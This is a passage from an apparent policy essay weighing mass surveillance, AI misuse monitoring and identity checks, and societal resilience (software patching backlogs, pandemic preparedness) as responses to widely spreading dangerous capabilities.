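A second check could greatly reduce false alarms. In one variation, Bostrom suggests sending an anonymized feed to 100 randomly chosen citizens and passing it to the authorities only if at least 10 find it suspicious. Suppose each viewer has a 5 percent chance of suspecting an innocent person and a 20 percent chance of suspecting a real plotter. If the viewers' errors are independent, the panel refers about 3 percent of the innocent cases and 99.8 percent of the real ones to the authorities. The 8 million false alarms fall to about 225,000, or 28 per attacker. But the errors would probably not be independent, since viewers who know little chemistry may all find the same hobbyist alarming.

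Another option is to watch fewer people. If the system catches every attacker in the group it watches,

*innocent people flagged per attacker ≈ false-alarm rate / attackers' share of the group*

so a smaller group improves the ratio only if attackers are more common in it.

| Group under watch | Attackers in it | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 billion people | 8,000 | 8 million | 1,000 |
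| 8 million people chosen at random | 8 | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| 8 million people among whom attackers are 100 times as common | 800 | 8,000 | 10 |
| 80,000 suspects, 1 percent of them attackers | 800 | About 80 | 0.1 |

Watching only the third group would also miss 7,200 of the 8,000 attackers, unless people outside the group lacked the means to attack. Narrow monitoring therefore works best while a choke point still limits who has the capability. Bostrom's argument is about a situation where no such choke point exists.

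He does consider narrower versions, such as requiring tags only for "individuals of heightened concern". A milder version would keep people under weak suspicion away from dangerous equipment and materials, so someone flagged by mistake would lose access to a laboratory but remain free.

Some American evidence supports narrower monitoring. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reviewed the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The board judged another program, which targeted particular foreigners abroad, to be valuable.

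### Watching laboratories and AI users

In the United States, institutions that handle dangerous pathogens must assess the suitability of employees who will have access to them, and federal agencies also vet those employees. These controls became more important after the anthrax letters of 2001. An expert panel later concluded that the researcher whom investigators blamed had a psychiatric history that would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the authorities had known about it. Careful vetting might therefore have stopped him, though warning signs are easier to recognize afterwards.

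Bostrom sees two weaknesses in this system. Countries don't coordinate their rules, so a would-be attacker can look for a country with laxer ones. The checks also focus on microbe samples, while the danger increasingly comes from information and technology. He would extend background checks to more laboratories and kinds of experiment, monitor scientists at work, and make it easier for colleagues to report concerns.

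AI companies have begun to check some of their customers in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask a user for a government photo ID and a live selfie before allowing access to certain capabilities, or as part of other safety and compliance checks. Anthropic promises to use the data only to confirm who the user is.

Even a check of this kind can shut out honest users. In October 2026, Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said they had lost their accounts after identity checks, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason. Nationality would be a nearly useless sign of malicious intent, because almost everyone it flagged would be innocent.

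Unlike an identity check, misuse monitoring looks at what customers do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, which involved cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, conventional weapons, biological misuse, fraud and distillation. The users included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions. Only one case, of distillation, involved the company's strongest class of models. Anthropic also passed intelligence to the authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate.

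These cases show that monitoring catches some serious misuse, including by governments, but not what share it catches. Anthropic chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones, and no company can count the misuse it fails to notice. A long list of cases could mean that the monitoring is good or that misuse is common.

Monitoring doesn't reach someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because no company sees the requests. If monitoring stops 95 percent of attackers who use hosted models, but 80 percent of attackers run models themselves, it stops only 19 percent of all attackers. Stricter monitoring also gives attackers a reason to switch to open-weight models, so companies could report less misuse while the total stayed the same.

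A government could try to close this gap by putting monitoring software on every computer, but that would again mean watching everyone. In the High-tech Panopticon, the authorities wouldn't have to break encryption, because the cameras would record what people type and read. But an officer watching someone's screen would still have to distinguish an attack from a security test. And a model working on its own could continue while its owner slept, so the cameras would record nothing suspicious.

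### The danger from the watchers

Bostrom acknowledges that the remedy could be disastrous. A despot could use it to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life. People who believed everything they did was recorded might become "blandly conventional". He doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers, only that the possibility of a black ball adds a reason to build the system, which grows stronger the more likely a black ball is.

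Bostrom argues against waiting until a specific weapon appears, because a reliable monitoring system would take many years to build and there might be only hours or days of warning, for example if a blogger explained how to misuse a newly published laboratory result. One answer is to build the system early and leave it mostly switched off. He quotes a warning about this from the civil-liberties writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined cameras in every home that the police could turn on only with a warrant. Even if officials respected the law for years, the cameras would be hard to dismantle and would remain available to anyone who later wanted to abuse them. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" but thinks the risk might be worth taking. Starting a careful project before a crisis could also preempt a worse one.

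A monitoring system on standby may do harm even if nobody ever abuses it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum makes this argument about mass data collection, as the security expert Bruce Schneier recounts in *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use*. She draws on Philip Pettit's idea of domination, the power to interfere in someone else's affairs. On this view, people lose some freedom as soon as a government can watch them at will.

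Technical safeguards might limit that power. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system and showing officials only the information they need. The approval requirement offers no protection once one party controls all of those bodies.

The scientist Michael Nielsen is wary of Bostrom's remedy but more hopeful about safeguards. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he asks whether someone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic risks and protect liberty at least as well as present arrangements do. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA seem to have done, given that Apple knows more about him than the Stasi knew about the typical East German. He thinks there are easy improvements to make, because most surveillance systems have had little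 outside oversight. But Apple can't arrest anyone, a point Nielsen partly concedes, so the comparison with the Stasi is weaker than it looks.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, expect governments to abuse such powers because they have often abused emergency powers before. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and its provisions later supported a large surveillance network. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments invoked more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the disaster's severity. This is only a correlation, and badly run governments may both invoke more powers and handle disasters worse.

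Cremer and Kemp overstate Bostrom's position when they call surveillance his "preferred solution". He writes that a general defense against easy weapons would require surveillance, but his more immediate suggestions are the laboratory checks described above. Their main worry still holds, because an aspiring autocrat could cite his argument and leave out his reservations.

Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry (2023) have a related concern about who decides. *Existential security* treats Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic example of applying the logic of national security to the whole of humanity. They argue that risks can be distant and uncertain, unlike direct and looming threats, so governments that treat risks as threats can justify exceptional measures almost without limit. A "global security elite" might then pursue its own interests in humanity's name.

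Tyranny would be especially hard to reverse if the system covered the world. Bostrom argues that if a single attack could kill billions, no state could be allowed to opt out, even one whose constitution protected privacy. He adds that one dominant superpower could, in theory, impose the system on everyone else. If the system then became tyrannical, no free country would remain to shelter dissidents or show that another form of government works. Even a 0.1 percent chance per year that someone captures the system would add up to almost 10 percent over a century.

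*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) concludes that a stable regime of this kind would itself be an existential catastrophe under the philosopher Toby Ord's definition. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) likewise says that intense surveillance to prevent misuse could be an overcorrection that leads to permanent totalitarian rule. If so, the choice is between two risks of catastrophe, and nobody has good estimates of how likely either is.

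Surveillance of the public also does little about people who already have power. Cremer and Kemp point out that the main creators of catastrophic technologies often control the surveillance: military establishments, huge technology companies and powerful states. Bostrom agrees that domestic surveillance can't stop states from attacking one another, and thinks it could make war more likely. Some of the officers at the monitoring stations could be dangerous too. If one person in a million would cause mass destruction, about four of the four million officers would.

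Legitimate research would probably suffer before any of this happened. The legal scholar Neil Richards argues that people need privacy to develop unconventional ideas. Some evidence suggests that surveillance also discourages reading. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that traffic to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles dropped after the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance. In the High-tech Panopticon, a scientist growing a dangerous virus to test a vaccine would look much more like an attacker than most people do, so false alarms would fall most heavily on those working on defenses.

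Cremer and Kemp would rather stop dangerous technologies than watch everyone who might misuse them. They point to a 1976 treaty against using weather modification in war, which seems to have curtailed further research. A ban has to come early because it can't recall a method that has already spread. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes mapping future technologies to identify the dangerous ones in advance. Such a map could let governments restrict a few lines of research before they needed to monitor people, although it would also show attackers where to look.

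## Preparing for the capability to spread

The controls described so far are meant to keep people from getting or using a dangerous capability. A government can instead accept that many people will eventually have it, and work to make attacks less harmful. Containment is then mainly a way to gain time for that work.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes this case in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She accepts most of the argument for strict control. Advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon, some people would try, and society can't yet reliably stop them. She rejects only the conclusion that the answer is to keep such models out of people's hands indefinitely. Her argument has three steps:

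1. The danger comes from a fixed capability, which keeps getting cheaper to reproduce once one developer has reached it.
2. A government that wants to deny it permanently therefore has to restrict more and more people, until it is checking on anyone with a good gaming computer. The restrictions become more invasive and also work less well.
3. The time between the capability's first appearance and its wide availability is an "adaptation buffer". During that time, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can build defenses.

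To illustrate the second step, Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept falling. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She would lengthen the buffer by having developers keep their leading models private for a while, to delay wide availability, and test whether their models help novices make weapons, to give earlier warning. In early 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues that summer found at most a modest effect, so society may have had more time than she feared.

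Toner doesn't promise that this will work. She is pessimistic if AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil. The plan could fail against even a single threat if the buffer is very short or the defenses are very hard to build. Someone might also discover a technique that makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

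She reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to deny these models to terrorists indefinitely, although they also describe nonproliferation as a way to gain time. She finds that many other advocates of denial, when pressed, want a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own view. Much of the disagreement is therefore about priorities, since a government that expects denial to last has less reason to pay for defenses.

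### Why one choke point is brittle

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that a regime depending on a single choke point can fail all at once, for example if someone finds a much cheaper way to train models. The damage will be worse if society has neglected its other defenses.

If five independent defenses each stop half of all attacks, (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent, of attacks get through. If one of the defenses fails completely, that rises to about 6 percent. A single control that stops 97 percent of attacks is just as effective while it works, but if it fails completely, every attack gets through. Real defenses aren't fully independent, but they rarely all fail at once.

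Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence comes from computer security. For years, fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of malformed inputs until something breaks, have found flaws on a scale no person could match. Although anyone can download one, fuzzers became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes were rough, and that 15-year-olds once brought down major shopping sites and search engines. The precedent is also weaker than it looks, because a fuzzer only finds the flaw and a skilled person still had to turn it into an attack, whereas the best models of 2026 can do both.

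*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to list the possible defenses by dividing the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions on AI act on the first two stages. Adaptation acts on the other three, on the assumption that the capability will spread. It helps people avoid harmful use, defend against the initial harm, or remedy its effects. The biological row below extends the paper's scheme.

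| Threat | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized phishing emails | Make staff contact details harder to find | Train staff, and let few people open sensitive files | Keep false documents among the real ones to mislead a thief |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Agree with other countries on prosecution | Use AI in defense, and share warnings | Keep spare capacity and plans for rapid repair |
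| Engineered pathogen | Screen orders for DNA and materials | Stockpile respirators | Detect the outbreak early, treat and vaccinate |

The scheme helps planners notice gaps, such as when a power company has spent everything on keeping intruders out and has no plan for restarting the grid. It doesn't show that any of the measures would be enough.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

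Cyberattack is the best test so far, because defenders had time to prepare between the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights in late August.

People found more flaws in 2026. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that 93,450 software vulnerabilities had been published that year by November 9. Clubic's November article *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* put the share that attackers exploit at about 1.4 percent, much as before. That steady share is only mildly reassuring, because it would mean that attackers exploited about 1,300 of the 93,450, roughly twice as many as in all of 2025.

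Fixing flaws went more slowly. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Anyone may inspect and reuse this software, and volunteers often maintain it.

| Status on November 2, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
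| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in a released version | 629 |

Maintainers had thus fixed about 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. VulnCheck, whose analysis Poireault (2026) covers in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a much lower figure, 217 fixed, with 4,866 more reported. According to Cornelißen (2026) in *Glasswing*, the figures differ because VulnCheck counted only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the 629 include every flaw for which a fix has come out, whether or not the maintainer replied. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its sharp tone.

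The choice of definition matters even more for the trend. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes between early September and early November, while Anthropic's broader count rose by 208 from its September level of 421 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Even at that faster pace, maintainers would need about three and a half years to fix the remaining 4,458 reported flaws, and models keep finding more. AISI estimates that open-weight models take four to seven months to reach the hacking skill of the best closed ones.

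Some of the backlog probably doesn't need fixing. More than half of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check. Of 34 published reports on curl, the maintainers judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities and six to be minor. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers agreed on only 51.3 percent. But someone still has to read every report to find the serious ones. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it is also "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check its findings.

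AI may eventually write the fixes as well. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious and complex flaws. The models seldom produced a complete repair that left the rest of the program working as before. They often closed one route to the flaw and left another open. The test used models from the first half of 2026 and hard cases, so it is weak evidence about newer models or simple flaws.

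Large companies have made better use of the time. In May, Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual. Glasswing members also fix flaws in their own products without reporting them publicly, so the public count understates what the program has achieved. Even an open-source project can keep up if it has enough people. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

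A released fix protects only those who install it. In October, Infosecurity Magazine reported Moody's finding that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. In the meantime, attackers can study the fix to learn about the flaw it corrects.

### Attacks that good practice would have stopped

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but none of the weaknesses involved were new, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers used AI agents that searched more thoroughly than people and cost little to run. The agents might find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection in minutes. The NCSC concluded that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

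This supports Toner's approach because it means defenders already know what to do. But the same advice has been available for years, and the victims are largely organizations that haven't followed it. The agency could also judge only the attacks it knew about. The AI agents it saw were noisy and easy to detect, so its sample may be missing quieter attacks.

Defenders also find it harder to hand their work to AI. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the target's computer, but a hospital can't let an agent experiment with the systems that keep patients alive.

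The standard for good practice is rising too. On December 1, the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, which contained no planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarizes the agency's advice as connecting fewer systems to the internet and patching within hours. An organization that now takes three months to patch would have to do it several hundred times faster.

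### How quickly an outbreak outruns its defenses

An outbreak grows while people are still preparing their response. Suppose infections double every five days, within the range of early estimates for COVID-19. Starting from 100 infected people,

*infections = 100 × 2^(days / 5)*

which gives 6,400 after 30 days and about 400,000 after 60. After 100 days the formula gives 105 million, although growth would slow before then as people stayed home or became immune. Detecting the outbreak ten days sooner would leave a quarter as many infections to deal with.

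Vaccines are too slow to be the first defense. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the first human trial of a vaccine began nine weeks later. Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine on December 2, almost eleven months after the sequence was published. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine research, wants to cut that time to 100 days. In the example, 100 days is still long enough for 20 doublings, and factories would then have to make billions of doses.

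| Defense | Time needed once an outbreak starts | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Days to weeks | Routine testing of sewage, patients or travelers |
| Respirators | Days from a stockpile, months from new factories | The stockpile |
| Broad-spectrum antiviral drugs | Days if a suitable drug is in stock | Years of research, then production |
| A new vaccine | 100 days as a goal, 11 months for COVID-19 | Tested designs and spare factory capacity |

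Respirators and better detection are valuable because they can work against a pathogen nobody has seen before. If each infected person would normally infect three others, an outbreak shrinks once precautions prevent more than two-thirds of infections. Respirators could provide much of that reduction, at least among the workers who keep hospitals, food and power running. But in March 2020 the US national stockpile held only about 1 percent of the masks that officials thought a severe year-long pandemic would require.

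A deliberate release could be worse than a natural outbreak. In the example, an attacker who infected 10,000 people at the start, instead of 100, would shorten the time available by 33 days. Kevin Esvelt, whose team ordered the disguised influenza fragments, argued in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that even a 100-day vaccine could come too late against a fast-spreading virus released in several places. He therefore puts more weight on early detection and protective equipment.

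Toner recommends much the same measures, along with vaccines that work against many strains, though she stresses that she isn't a biosecurity expert. Kapoor and Narayanan would also act before any release. They suggest paying trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds using AI, so that governments can find gaps in their controls on materials.

### When defense isn't enough

Those who favor denial can reply that some attacks have no adequate defense. Shelters and field hospitals save some people in a nuclear attack, but nothing protects buildings or people close to the blast. If people could make a hydrogen bomb at a kitchen sink, as Bostrom imagines, no amount of preparation would make the spread of that ability tolerable.

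Kapoor and Narayanan's reasoning is compatible with this. They call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Such interventions need a stronger justification, especially when a less restrictive alternative such as resilience is available. If there is no defense against a weapon, resilience isn't available, and the case for denial is much stronger.

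Advocates of denial can also reply that a defense may exist but arrive too late. The open-source backlog supports this point. Defenders have to reach every target, because an attacker needs to find only one that is unprotected. If 95 percent of 10,000 hospitals update their systems in time, 500 remain exposed, and an AI agent can check all 10,000 with little effort.

Whether resilience is enough therefore depends on two things. The defense has to reduce the harm to a level society can bear, and it has to be in place before the buffer ends:

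*warning before the capability appears + time until it is widely available > time to build and install the defense*

Suppose tests give three months' warning and open-weight models catch up six months after the capability appears. Defenders then have nine months, which is enough to install most software updates but not to replace a water company's old control computers if that takes three years. The company would need more than two extra years of delay or warning, or some quicker protection, such as disconnecting the computers from the internet.

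Biological defenses need a slightly different schedule, because nobody can make a vaccine against an unknown pathogen before the attack. The detection network, the respirators and the factories can still be ready when the buffer ends. They would also help against natural outbreaks, so the money spent on them wouldn't be wasted if no attack came.

Based on the 2026 evidence, resilience looks feasible against most of the cyberattacks seen so far, provided that organizations adopt known precautions. It looks much less adequate against a pathogen that spreads quickly and kills many of the people it infects. Denial is more valuable in that case, as is every month it adds to the buffer.

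### Who does the work and who pays

Nonproliferation requires cooperation from a few AI companies and chip makers, while resilience requires it from thousands of organizations that have never had much to do with AI.

| Work | Who has to do it | Who mostly pays |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software | Software companies and open-source maintainers | The companies, donors and unpaid volunteers |
| Installing fixes and replacing old systems | Hospitals, schools, utilities and local governments | Their own budgets |
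| Warning and coordinating | National cyber agencies such as the NCSC | Taxpayers |
| Disease detection and stockpiles | Public health agencies | Taxpayers |
| Vaccine and drug capacity | Manufacturers and research funders | Taxpayers, charities and investors |
| Forecasting dangerous capabilities | AI companies and government AI institutes | The companies and taxpayers |

Kapoor and Narayanan expect the government to provide much of the money, pass the necessary laws, run early-warning systems and spread information quickly. They would extend AI-assisted security testing to schools, hospitals and power grids, and pay experts who report flaws in products, including those not made by technology companies. They concede that the US government isn't known for doing this work well. The work requires many agencies to act together, while an order to an AI company requires only a decision by the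 executive branch. Restrictions are also more politically satisfying, because they burden the companies that created the risk.

The cost of resilience is a real weakness. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that AI companies don't have to pay, but somebody does. A small hospital pays the full price of replacing its computers, while part of the benefit goes to other organizations that an attacker could have reached through them. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed and calls for urgent investment.

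AI companies have contributed more to finding flaws than to fixing them. Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations. Split evenly among the 680 projects that had received Anthropic's reports by November, the donations would come to less than $6,000 each, which wouldn't pay a programmer for long.

Defense can remain underfunded even when governments accept the need for it. Bernardi and colleagues compare adaptation to AI with adaptation to climate change, and cite an OECD estimate that 27 percent of climate finance goes to adaptation. Governments could recover some of the cost of resilience from AI developers through a levy or liability for harm. Developers would then have a reason to consider that cost before releasing a model, but a developer in another country could publish a model's weights without paying anything.
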